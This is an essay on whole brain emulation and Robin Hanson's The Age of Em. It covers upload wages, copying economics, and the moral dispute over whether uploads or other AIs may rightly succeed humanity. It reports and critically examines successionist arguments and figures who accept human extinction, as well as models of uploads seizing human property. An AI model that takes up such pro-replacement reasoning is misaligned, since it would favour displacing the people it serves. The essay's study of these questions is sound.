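# Uploaded minds as successors or slaves: how to judge a future run by copied people

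## What is the uploaded-mind scenario?

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed software model of one scanned brain, so that the model thinks and behaves as that brain would. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. A person in this form would be an upload, and because software costs almost nothing to duplicate, one upload could become a thousand or a million, each with the same memories up to the moment of copying. Writers have argued since at least 1994 about what would follow if such copies did most of the world's work. *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, is the fullest account ("em" is his word for an upload), and much of the moral debate concerns the world he describes there.

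### Scan, model, run

Emulation would take three steps. First, technicians would scan a brain. They would fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, and image each section finely enough to trace every neuron and every synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. This kind of scanning destroys the brain. Second, they would build a model. The scan shows which cells connect to which, but not how each type of cell responds to signals. Neuroscientists would have to learn that separately, largely from recordings of living brains, and then assign the right behaviour to every cell in the model. Third, a computer would run the model, connected to robotic or virtual eyes, ears and hands.

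Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) compares uploading a mind to porting software. A programmer can move an old program to a new machine without understanding the program, as long as she understands the language it is written in. Emulation likewise requires good models of small units such as cells and synapses, but very little theory of how the whole brain produces a thought. The scenario depends heavily on this limited understanding, because builders who do not understand what they have copied cannot redesign it much. Uploads would therefore start with ordinary human habits, affections and fears.

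*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field and sets a strict test for emulation, which must reproduce a brain's outputs by running the same internal causes. A system that only matches the outputs is a simulation, such as a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, the model will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

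Real progress towards passing this test is confined to small animals. Researchers have complete wiring maps, or connectomes, of a worm with about 300 neurons and of the adult fruit fly. They have mapped about one cubic millimetre of the human brain, and had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells they identified there. The cost of mapping has dropped from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for larval zebrafish. But the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to the website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, so mapping one at $100 per neuron would cost $8.6 trillion.

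Recording living brains is harder still. No team has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect coverage of large brains to stay limited for the foreseeable future. Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data. According to GEN's *Brain simulation*, a group that included the Allen Institute has run a model of a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons, but nobody yet has the measurements needed to make such a model match a particular mouse.

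The company Eon Systems announced that it had joined a complete fruit-fly brain emulation, with over 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported, and its representatives spoke of uploading. Neuroscientists at the University of Washington responded with *The digital sphinx*, in which they attached a network based on the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained the layers in between until the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so a convincing gait is poor evidence that the right animal's brain is producing it. Two peer reviewers wondered whether rhythmic circuits in the worm had really contributed to the walking, but they accepted the warning about reading too much into behaviour. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon, said he had told the company not to declare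 that it had uploaded a fly without very good evidence. Hanson, another adviser, reposted the remark, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives an estimate of "likely a few decades" for a human brain.

### The world of *The Age of Em*

Hanson assumes that emulation becomes cheap within perhaps a century, that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that nobody can alter uploads beyond a limited set of tweaks. He also assumes that uploads come before human-level artificial intelligence of any other kind. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* disputed this last assumption at the time, arguing that engineers have usually built a working machine long before they understood the biological version. Its example was the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which did not flap its wings.

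Given those assumptions, companies would scan many people but copy only a few of them. An employer who can hire the same excellent software engineer ten thousand times has little use for the next best one, so most wages would go to the copies of about 1,000 originals, people roughly as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists or heads of state. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and he expects its members to trust one another more than families or identical twins do now. The copies would live and work mostly in virtual reality, on hardware packed into a few hot, dense cities. They would work perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it. Most would be short-lived, made for one task and then ended or archived.

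Uploads would also run at many speeds. The cost of running one rises roughly in proportion to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Hanson assumes that a typical upload runs at a thousand times human speed, which means it experiences almost three years in one calendar day.

The economy would grow quickly because workers could be copied. Raising and training a skilled worker now takes decades, far longer than building a machine. If factories could make workers as quickly as equipment, labour would no longer limit production. Hanson estimates the pace of growth in two ways. Factories and machine shops today take about one to three months to make a mass of machinery equal to what they contain. And if the next jump in growth resembles the earlier ones, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, the economy would double in a week to a month. He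 uses one month in his calculations. The world economy now takes about fifteen years to double; if it doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University, called this the book's "single craziest claim" in a review for Econlib (2016). He listed several things that would slow growth: zoning, scarce natural resources, a shortage of good locations, and any crucial task that uploads did badly and biological humans had to do at their usual pace. These objections weaken the growth estimate more than the scenario itself, because the supply of copied workers could outgrow the demand for labour even in an economy that took years to double.

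Biological humans in this world cannot compete for jobs, so they live on their investments. They own everything at first, so Hanson expects their total wealth to rise fast even as their share of the world's wealth shrinks. He compares them with retirees, whom societies seldom kill or rob. This comparison can reassure only people with assets. Andy Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, took the book to imply that anyone without capital or government support would die. Caplan doubts that even the owners would be safe. Uploads would live through millennia in one human year, so if each of their generations had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, he puts the chance of a seizure within that year at around 40 per cent. That figure assumes about a hundred generations with equal and independent odds. Hanson would reply that uploads who rely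 on the same courts and banks as humans have a lasting reason to leave human property alone.

The era would last a year or two of calendar time, which a typical upload would experience as one or two thousand years. Hanson does not try to predict what comes next.

### Why copying pushes wages to subsistence

People object more on moral grounds to the uploads' pay than to their speeds or cities. Hanson expects nearly all uploads to earn a subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of keeping the worker running. He expects this even if employers are not cruel and do not conspire. An example with invented numbers shows his reasoning.

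Suppose that an hour of skilled contract drafting sells for 100 and that running an upload costs 1 an hour. Suppose also that 1,000 lawyers do this work, and that the hourly price halves each time their number doubles. The first upload to enter the trade earns about 100 an hour, leaving about 99 after running costs. That profit gives someone a reason to pay for a second copy, whether the upload herself, an employer, or a lender who takes a share of the copy's earnings. The copy needs no schooling, starts work at once, and also earns far more than it costs. Making further copies stays profitable as long as an hour of work sells for more than it costs to run an upload for an hour.

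| Lawyers at work | Price of an hour | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 99 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 49 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0 |

Copying stops at 100,000 because another copy would not cover its costs. Clients spend as much on contracts as before but get a hundred times as much drafting, and nearly all the money now goes on hardware and power. A biological lawyer who needs 20 an hour for food and rent had already quit when the workforce passed 5,000.

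The contract lawyer is Hanson's own example from 1994, though the figures are not. He pointed out that the arrangement can take hold even if hardly anyone agrees to it. An upload only has to judge that her copy would have a life worth living, meaning one with more good than bad in it for the copy, at the lower wage and after repaying the loan for its hardware. If a few capable uploads judge so, their copies come to make up the trade's workforce, and the wage falls to near the lowest that any one of them will accept.

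In practice the wage would settle a little above 1. Hanson told Gizmodo that the floor is the cost of hardware, plus the cost of training for the job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete. Training adds very little. If it costs 1,000,000 to train the lawyer and there are 100,000 copies, each copy's share is 10, which adds 0.01 to the hourly wage over 1,000 hours of work. *The Age of Em* gives a wider margin. With about 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs, almost all wages come within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, which means no more than about 4 in the example.

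Unlike a poor human, an upload earning $1 an hour need not be hungry, ill or cold, since virtual comforts are cheap. But it cannot afford much time off, because running it costs as much when it is idle as when it is working.

Governments could interrupt the process by restricting copying or setting a minimum wage, and Hanson accepts that such laws could keep wages up. But he doubts they would apply widely enough. If one country forbids copying, another can allow it, and a worldwide limit would need surveillance strict enough to find hidden copies. In 1994 he preferred to tax uploads and copies and give the proceeds to whoever lost by the change. He admitted in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

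Scarce hardware would also keep the price of work up, but the workers might not receive the money. If the world had machines for only 10,000 lawyers, an hour of legal work would sell for 10. But if there were more willing copies than machines, the copies would bid up the rent for a place to run until most of the 10 went to the hardware's owners.

Cartels could keep wages above subsistence. If only one clan could do a certain job, its members might agree to stop at 2,000 copies and keep the wage at 50. Hanson expects some clans to limit their numbers this way, if only to recover the cost of training. He also claims that clan members trust one another deeply, which makes such restraint more plausible than it would be among strangers. It would fail once a second clan acquired the same skill and chose to undercut the first. The forecast of subsistence wages therefore depends on rivalry between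 clans, and it is weakest in trades where very few originals are good enough.

### Forecast, value and wrong

People arguing about this future tend to mix up three questions: what would happen if emulation became cheap, whether the result would be good, and whether anyone would be wronged, in the sense of having a just complaint about how others treated them. Caplan's attack on monthly doubling concerns only the first. In the same review, he replies to Hanson's remark that near-subsistence pay was normal for almost all animals, and for almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, by saying that no parent would find this reassuring about a child. Here the two agree about the wage and disagree about how good or bad it would be. Whether anyone is wronged is a separate question, because a world could contain an enormous amount of happiness even though employers had created some of its workers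 to labor under threat of pain, or be bleak even though nobody in it had treated anybody unjustly.

Hanson presents the book as a forecast, not as advocacy. He told Fitch that he was trying to be "positive and not normative", economists' terms for describing how things are and judging how they ought to be. He asks whether the scenario is good or bad, and whether people should encourage it, only near the end, in the chapter *Choices*. He finds that the em world does well by the standard most people apply to the distant future, which is how warm and moral its residents are, and also by a utilitarian count of lives worth living. He recommends speeding up research on models of brain cells. The 1994 article had already advised politically active readers to sow "seeds of acceptance". A reader can reject these judgments and recommendations and still accept the argument about wages, which does not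 assume that the outcome is desirable.

Capable AI not copied from a brain has arrived before uploads. The book assumed that such research would be less than halfway to human ability when uploads appeared. The moral questions still apply, because they concern what people may do with minds they can copy at will, pay almost nothing and select for compliance. They arise for any machine with interests of its own, as well as for uploads that come later.

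The moral dispute has two main positions. The slavery charge, which Caplan pressed in a later Econlib post, is that most uploads would be owned, or controlled as if owned, by those they work for. The successor view is that uploads or other machine minds are humanity's rightful heirs, so people can welcome their taking over much as parents welcome the day their children do.

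## Are uploads our descendants, and would that justify their taking over?

People who welcome succession may believe that machine minds would be humanity's descendants, that their lives would be more valuable than human lives, or that they will prevail whatever anyone does. Someone can accept one of these claims without the others. In *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander separates successionism, in which AIs rule by killing humans or overriding their interests, from "handoverism", in which humans put AIs in charge because humans would do better that way. As an example of handover, he imagines an army of George Washington emulations, loyal to democracy and free of sordid desires. A biological human could welcome such guardians for purely selfish reasons. But people who hold the successor view must explain why uploads may take over even if that leaves biological humans worse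 off.

### Descent

The best-known image for the argument from descent is the title of *Mind Children* (1988), in which Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, presents intelligent machines as the offspring of human minds and culture. Hanson restates the idea in terms of natural selection in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. He observes that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even different ones. In the general theory of selection, a descendant is something that an earlier thing caused, that resembles it, and that tends to produce more of the same. The resemblance can pass through DNA or through culture, which Hanson thinks has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years. By this definition, a novel is a descendant of its author. Advanced AIs are descendants too, because they inherit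 nearly everything in human culture that they can absorb, and Hanson concludes that people have reason to indulge them.

One complaint in the comments under the post is that biologists reserve the word "descendant" for biological offspring, but Hanson can define his terms as he likes. A more serious complaint is that a definition doesn't determine whom people should care about. People love their children because of instincts and traditions that developed around human children, and those feelings need not extend to everything else that fits the definition. Hanson's premise also describes only what evolved creatures tend to do, which is not a guide to what people should do. Some animals, for example, eat their weaker young.

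Responsibility is a better reason than resemblance to care about uploads. Parents owe care to a child who is nothing like them because they brought the child into the world, and adoptive parents owe it to a child who shares none of their DNA because they took the child on. Likewise, whoever makes an upload owes it something simply because they have made someone who depends on others for hardware and power. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025 for his work on AI, extends the comparison with children to AIs not copied from anyone. In an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button that turned their child off if it did the wrong thing. Few parents would want one, but most would still stop a grown child from burning down the house.

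Descent, or the responsibility that usually comes with it, can support duties of care without supporting a right to displace anyone. A daughter can expect her parents to feed her, and perhaps to leave her something when they die, but being their child does not justify evicting them while they are alive. Hanson's criteria support a similar conclusion. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those who inherit the most from us, most need our support, do the least harm to other descendants, and are most likely to spread widely. Biological grandchildren are descendants too, so uploads who dispossessed them would have a weaker claim to indulgence. Hanson's contrast between descendants and rivals would also stop holding once uploads existed, because they would be both.

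In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that creating such offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after our deaths. That is a reason to create them, especially for anyone who fears that nobody will carry on what they care about. But uploads could provide this benefit while living alongside biological humans, without replacing them.

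### Greater value

The most careful case for replacement comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in the journal *Bioethics*. His argument has four premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that match human minds in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity for joy.
2. They will be able to leave out ageing, cruelty and the other traits that make human lives worse.
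3. Where people can greatly improve the welfare of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would support better lives if they went to artificial beings.

He concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave its resources to these beings.

The argument's moral conclusion depends mostly on the third premise. Shiller defends it by comparing it with a duty that most people accept, the duty not to wreck the climate for a small gain today. But different policies lead different people to meet and have different children, so the people who suffered from the damage would not have existed without it, and no particular person would be worse off. Shiller infers that the wrong must lie in choosing a lower level of welfare over a higher one. If so, he sees no good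 reason to condemn lowering the welfare of future generations while excusing a failure to raise it.

He rules out force and suicide. People would have fewer children, or none, and the last humans would live in comfort with artificial companions. He leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, and he would accept small communities of humans for variety. To the objection that struggle gives life its depth, he answers that designers could include as much difficulty as is good for a mind, and that evolution is unlikely to have produced the right amount, just as parents do not teach their children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. He also doubts that medicine could perfect humans as easily as engineers could build new beings from scratch, and even perfected humans would need farmland.

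A critic can resist the comparison with the climate by arguing that people owe their successors a decent life and nothing more. On this view, wrecking the climate would be wrong if it pushed lives below that level, but having human children who live decently would be permissible, even if happier machines were possible. The critic must then also accept policies that make future lives much worse, as long as those lives remain decent.

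Even if every premise is true, the argument covers only a replacement that does little harm to living people. Hanson's uploads would gain their place through competition, without needing the consent of those who lost by it. Defending that outcome by its greater value requires adding up gains and losses across different people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten billion humans each lose a life worth 50, for a total loss of 500 billion. A trillion uploads with lives worth 1 each would more than offset that loss, though none of the gain would go to anyone who lost. With enough uploads, replacement would produce the higher total however badly the humans died. Anyone who thinks that a person may not be sacrificed merely because others gain more will reject this method.

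Scarcity is also less pressing in Hanson's forecast than in Shiller's argument. If output doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and today's world output would equal about 0.025 per cent of output at the year's end. Land and food might become more expensive, but an economy of that size could support its biological humans with a tiny part of its income.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, makes a looser case for what he calls a worthy successor. His definition, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted from a Wired report, is an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Sigal Samuel heard him speak and described the talk in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). He said that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and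 that humanity is the torch that now carries its flame. He asked why we should not let AI carry it further, if it could, and create kinds of bliss that humans cannot imagine.

A torch can light another torch and keep burning, so the image supports creating new minds but not the loss of the old ones. Faggella's definition also depends on what "you" would gladly prefer, and it gives a successor no authority over people who would prefer something else. Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to rank species from a cosmic vantage point, but it does not put humans above uploads, because an upload's life would matter to the upload.

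### Inevitability

Some successionists appeal to the direction of history. Samuel reports that Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement in 2022, speaks of having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly imagined many kinds of intelligence competing for resources until the best one wins, according to The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*. This amounts to arguing that more capable minds will sooner or later displace less capable ones and nobody can prevent it, so people should welcome it, or even hurry it along.

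Even if uploads would inevitably outcompete us, it does not follow that their taking over would be justified. Everyone will die, but that does not make death good or excuse murder. The argument needs the further premise that whatever wins a competition deserves to win. Whether selection brings progress of any kind is a separate question.

If uploads were bound to prevail, people would be wasting money on prevention and would do better to bargain over terms while they still owned everything. But that certainty is hard to establish. Hanson's doubts about a worldwide limit on copying show that such a limit would be difficult, not impossible. Biologists have been able to clone sheep since 1996, yet no one has credibly reported cloning a human. Copying workers would be far more profitable than cloning babies, so this example is only modest evidence that a limit could hold.

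*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay by a critic, argues that such beliefs appeal to people because AI progress and its dangers are painful to think about, and seeing replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. Shiller similarly suggests that attachment to our own species biases people against his conclusion. Both explanations may be right, but neither affects whether the arguments are sound.

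### Who holds these views now

Samuel's article of 28 May 2026 describes an invitation-only symposium that Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he could accept the end of humanity, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. A biologist preferred to merge humans with AI, and expected only a select group to make the transition. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the attendees that he wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella replied that most of them disagreed.

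Samuel says that this is not a fringe view. Her reporting shows that it has adherents in influential places, but we can't tell from an invited audience how common it is, even inside the AI companies. Sutton, a prominent scientist, has said similar things in public. When the essayist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA.

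Critics also quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, but neither man's words amount to an endorsement. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Altman guessed that humans would either serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system.) He hoped to avoid the first outcome and called a merge probably the best case, because two species that both wanted dominance would come into conflict. *The Nation* reports that he told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded, and that on 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

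Musk used the same image earlier. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes his August 2014 post hoping that humans were not just a bootloader for digital superintelligence, and his April 2025 post saying that it increasingly looked as if they were. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports an interview in which he said that humans must merge with machines to overcome an existential threat. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that in July 2025 he predicted AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said he would want to be there to see it even if it turned out badly. These remarks express fear, resignation and some curiosity. When Page argued in 2015 that people should let digital minds take over, Musk disagreed, and Page accused him of "speciesism".

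### Do uploads have a stronger claim than other AI?

The philosopher Émile Torres, who also wrote the article in The Nation, opposes every form of replacement and objects that the label "AI successionism" hides one of them. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who want to build autonomous AI from scratch, which would displace humans like an invasive species on an island, from people who want the new beings to be extensions of us, such as enhanced humans or uploads. Those who want extensions often reject successionism, and some expect biological humans to live on alongside the new beings. Torres finds this coexistence implausible because humans would be useless to their successors and would consume resources the successors wanted.

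An upload has a better claim to be a descendant than an AI such as a language model, because it would have a particular person's memories, affections and habits. A woman who refused to think of a language model as her child might well accept an upload of her mother as family. It is also harder to doubt that an upload has experiences. A successful emulation reproduces the causal processes inside the brain, so a sceptic must hold that experience depends on biology itself.

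The argument from greater value supports uploads less well. Shiller's second premise is that designers could leave out human vices, but builders who could not redesign the brains they copied would be unable to do this. Their uploads would not get arthritis, but they would keep human envy and cruelty. Removing those faults would also make the uploads less recognisably ours, so anyone who wants successors that both resemble us closely and are morally better will have to compromise on both.

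Uploads might also be the heirs of only a few people. Hanson expects most of them to be copies of about 1,000 people chosen by employers, or roughly one in every eight million alive today. Torres predicts in The Nation that billionaires would keep uploading for themselves. In either case, nearly everyone now living would share only a species and a culture with the uploads. Other AI would also inherit much of that culture, so the special claim of an uploaded mother or brother would apply to very few families.

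### What living humans could lose

Hanson foresees biological humans retiring, and he calls this a reasonable hope. He counts on shared courts and banks, as well as direct social ties between uploads and humans, to protect the retirees. Caplan sees nothing sad in such a retirement as long as it lasts. He points out that General Motors' shareholders do not assemble cars and that nobody feels sorry for them.

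He worries about how long it would last. He gets his figure of around 40 per cent a year by compounding a 0.5 per cent risk of seizure per generation. The chance that 100 generations in a row leave human property alone is 0.995^100, or about 61 per cent, so the chance of at least one seizure is about 39 per cent.

At 30 years each, a hundred generations would take three thousand years of upload experience. A typical upload would experience only about a thousand years in one calendar year, or about 33 generations. The risk depends heavily on the number of generations, and on the guess of 0.5 per cent:

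| Chance of seizure per generation | Over 33 generations | Over 100 generations | Over 200 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 39% | 63% |
| 1% | 28% | 63% | 87% |

Nobody has evidence that would settle which row is right, and the odds could change over time. Courts that had protected human property for twenty generations might be harder to overturn than new ones. But social ties might weaken, because a ten-minute phone call with a human would last about a week for a typical upload. The comparison with retirees is also weak, because young workers who respect pensions expect to grow old and draw one, while no upload will grow into a biological human.

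Hanson answered that Caplan thought he was offering more reassurance than he could, and that a reasonable hope is not the same as "don't worry". Caplan asked again whether his own argument was wrong, and claimed it meant humans would probably be wiped out within a year. That claim goes beyond his own figure, because 40 per cent is less than even odds and seizing property is not the same as killing people. But humans who could not earn a living wage and had lost their savings would survive only on charity.

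Caplan asked Hanson how bad it would be if biological humans did not survive, and published the answer on Econlib (2016). On a scale from 0 (the worst future) to 10 (the best), Hanson gave a 2 to humanity continuing without any AI until it died out naturally. He gave a 5 to reaching the upload era with a decent chance of continuing further, and a 4.9 if biological humans became extinct a year later. On these numbers, the gain from reaching the upload era is thirty times the loss from human extinction.

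Caplan was appalled, and said that although he was not even slightly worried that robots would wipe out mankind, it would be "the worst thing that ever happened" if they did, and an infinite population of uploads would not mitigate it. He suspected that Hanson would be horrified to watch robots kill everyone he knew, and could not see how Hanson reconciled that with his scores. Hanson replied in the comments that the total value of the future is so large that a drop from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm. He also accused Caplan of making moral value depend on which atoms a creature contains.

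Hanson is right that a small fraction of an enormous total can be an enormous loss. But Caplan objects to letting gains for uploads offset that loss at all, so pointing out its size does not answer him. Part of their disagreement is about consciousness. Caplan concedes elsewhere that Hanson's lack of interest in biological humans would make sense if uploads were literally conscious, but he doubts that they would be. Someone who shares this doubt will see an upload world as close to empty and will not accept any score for its inhabitants as compensation.

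A reader named Jared asked Econlib's audience to imagine waking up to find that everyone had moved into computers, mentally unchanged and with cheap robot bodies available. Biological humanity would be gone, but if people can survive uploading, nobody would have died, though they could still complain that no one had asked them. Biological humanity would also be gone if the copies of a thousand people took everyone else's property and left them to starve. Hanson's score of 4.9 applies to both cases, because he scored the extinction of biological humans without saying how it happened.

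## Does competition between minds preserve what makes life good?

The people in Jared's thought experiment move into computers with their minds unchanged. In Hanson's economy those minds might soon change, because employers would pay more for some traits than others. An upload who earns more than she costs to run can pay for copies of herself, and one who earns less loses her hardware. After many rounds of copying, most of the population would descend from the minds that earned the most relative to their running costs. Pleasure, play, friendship and perhaps consciousness would last only if minds with them earned at least as much as minds without them.

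The contract lawyers show how strict this test is. Suppose again that running an upload costs 1 an hour, and that copying has driven the price of an hour's legal work down to 1. A lawyer who works every hour she runs just covers her costs. One who spends a tenth of her time joking with friends earns only 0.9 for each hour of hardware, so she cannot pay for it unless the joking makes her working hours at least 11 per cent more productive. In general, an activity that takes up a share *s* of a worker's time has to raise her hourly output in the remaining time by *s*/(1 − *s*), which means that an activity taking half her time has to double it.

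Wages above subsistence would leave some time for leisure. A lawyer who earned 4 an hour, the top of Hanson's range, could cover her costs by working a quarter of the time. But she could also spend the surplus on copies of herself, and a clan that did so would soon undercut clans that chose leisure.

### Minds that hire out their thinking

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks where such a process might end. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution has led from simple cells to creatures with language and reason and so will probably keep leading somewhere good. One objection is that this progress may owe a lot to luck. Even if life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, anyone able to ask where evolution leads would live on one of the others and see only successes in their own past. His main objection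 is that even if past progress was not luck, that would not guarantee that it continues.

He offers two ways it could fail while minds and machines kept getting more complex. In the scenario he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, neuroscientists learn to separate an upload's abilities into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do her accounts. Later she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module scans her goals and runs her life for her. Uploads who insist on doing these things themselves, as some people still knit their own cardigans, lose ground to those who rent modules.

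The result could be a society full of complex, intelligent structures in which nobody feels anything. Bostrom points out that corporations and states are complex too, yet most people assume they have no feelings beyond those of their members. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, but he fears a world that lacks even conscious machines whose welfare matters.

The scenario rests on two guesses: that minds would keep outsourcing their abilities to separate modules, and that consciousness would disappear along the way. Bostrom concedes that the best arrangement might be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind, because a language module may work well only with the arithmetic and executive modules that developed alongside it. In that case outsourcing would stop early. As for consciousness, using a calculator does not make a person less conscious, so the loss would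 have to come from breaking up whatever produces experience, and nobody knows what that is. However, customers cannot tell whether a hired module feels anything, so few would pay extra for one that did.

Bostrom returned to these ideas in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi cites that chapter when he compares digital minds to whales, which lost the feet their ancestors had. Natural selection removes traits as well as adding them, and in the extreme case it would remove consciousness from digital minds because consciousness didn't increase their earnings.

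In Bostrom's other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers are still conscious but have hardly any of the experiences that people value for their own sake, such as humour, love, sport, parenting and conversation. The best-paid work is repetitive labour aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Modern comfort is poor evidence against this, he argues, because human desires have not adapted to modern conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, and very few men do. Average incomes have risen because people have children slowly and often choose to have few. A population of uploads, by contrast, could double in days. A state that guaranteed every upload an income but let them copy freely would soon go bankrupt. Even settling space at the speed of light would add resources only at a polynomial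 rate, while the number of copies could grow exponentially.

Bostrom calls agents who keep their consciousness and their hobbies eudaemonic, and contrasts them with agents who only maximise fitness, meaning their success at spreading. The eudaemonic agents could run out of resources and die out. They could also survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth shrank towards zero. Bostrom regards this too as a disaster, because the fitness-maximisers would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives. That is a judgement about missed opportunity, and a eudaemonic agent who kept everything she owned might not feel that she had lost anything. Bostrom also allows that robots without feelings could make the eudaemonic agents richer, if the robots produced more than they took.

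### Does leisure pay for itself?

In his Slate Star Codex review of Hanson's book, Scott Alexander places the upload economy partway along a progression that starts with the present and passes through uploads who have leisure, then uploads who have none. It ends in what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a search algorithm and its chief executive with a program. Automated banks replace its shareholders, and trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies replace its customers. Each step raises profits, and at the end the economy grows as fast as ever without serving anybody. Alexander is appalled by this outcome, which Land welcomes.

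He expects uploads to move quickly along the line. Psychiatric drugs can already suppress sexual desire or sharpen concentration. Software that produced the same effects in one region of an emulated brain would have no bodily side effects, and an employer could reload a damaged worker from a backup. He also worries about employers controlling their workers' reward centres. He sees almost no interesting difference between an upload economy that made full use of such tweaks and an economy without people.

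The last step, to an Ascended Economy of companies that serve nobody, needs more explanation than Alexander gives it. A company that serves nobody must have owners who want nothing, and in Hanson's forecast biological humans own everything at first. As long as courts protect their property, part of the economy will keep making what they ask for. The Ascended Economy can arise only if somebody takes their assets or the law lets companies be owned only by other companies.

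In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied by accusing Alexander of valuing people only when they are not working. Alexander wrote long essays while working full-time in a demanding job as a psychiatrist, and Hanson doubted that drugs to make him forget sex and focus on his immediate task would make him more productive overall. Human habits exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to throw them out. Rest restores performance, and people whose minds wander notice problems and opportunities that nobody assigned them to look for. Love and sex help hold relationships together, and workers who neglect relationships often lose out to those who cultivate them.

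Rest is the easiest of these to test with numbers, because Alexander's review quotes some from *The Age of Em*. Citing research from 2009 and 2012, Hanson writes that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and that rest restores about 1 per cent a minute. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by about 6 per cent, which a six-minute break restores. If fatigue kept building at the same rate through a twelve-hour day, which is a crude assumption, output would compare as follows.

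| Arrangement | Share of running time spent working | Average performance while working | Output per hour of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve hours without a break | 100% | 64% | 64% |
| Six-minute break after each hour | 91% | 97% | 88% |
| Rested copy takes over each hour | 100% | 97% | 97% |

On these figures, Hanson is right that breaks make up for the time they take, as long as the same worker has to carry on. But an employer of uploads could instead end the tired copy and start a rested one, which yields about 10 per cent more than giving breaks. In his book, Hanson expects many short-lived copies to last about an hour for this reason. Breaks would survive only in jobs where the worker's memory of the last hour is worth more than that 10 per cent. Research on human workers cannot show how many such jobs there would be, because human employers have never been able to replace a tired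 worker with a rested copy.

Holidays could shrink in the same way. Alexander describes an upload who takes every day off. Each morning, a company makes a thousand copies of the upload, which work for 24 hours and then end. Each copy remembers a life of almost constant holiday, and this memory survives selection because it makes workers cheerful. Yet about 99.9 per cent of the time that these minds experience is work.

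Mind-wandering and attachment are stronger examples for Hanson, because a fresh copy cannot notice a flaw in last week's plan or maintain a friendship it has not had time to form. He makes a similar case for play in *Play Will Persist*. Foragers and farmers played even though most of them lived near subsistence, and many animals play too. Young animals spend an estimated 2 to 15 per cent of their daily calories on play, and one biologist saw sea lions kill 26 seal pups, 22 of which had been playing just beforehand. Natural selection would hardly have kept such a dangerous habit unless it brought large benefits. Hanson suggests that play helps animals practise skills, discover new ones, build trust and establish rank.

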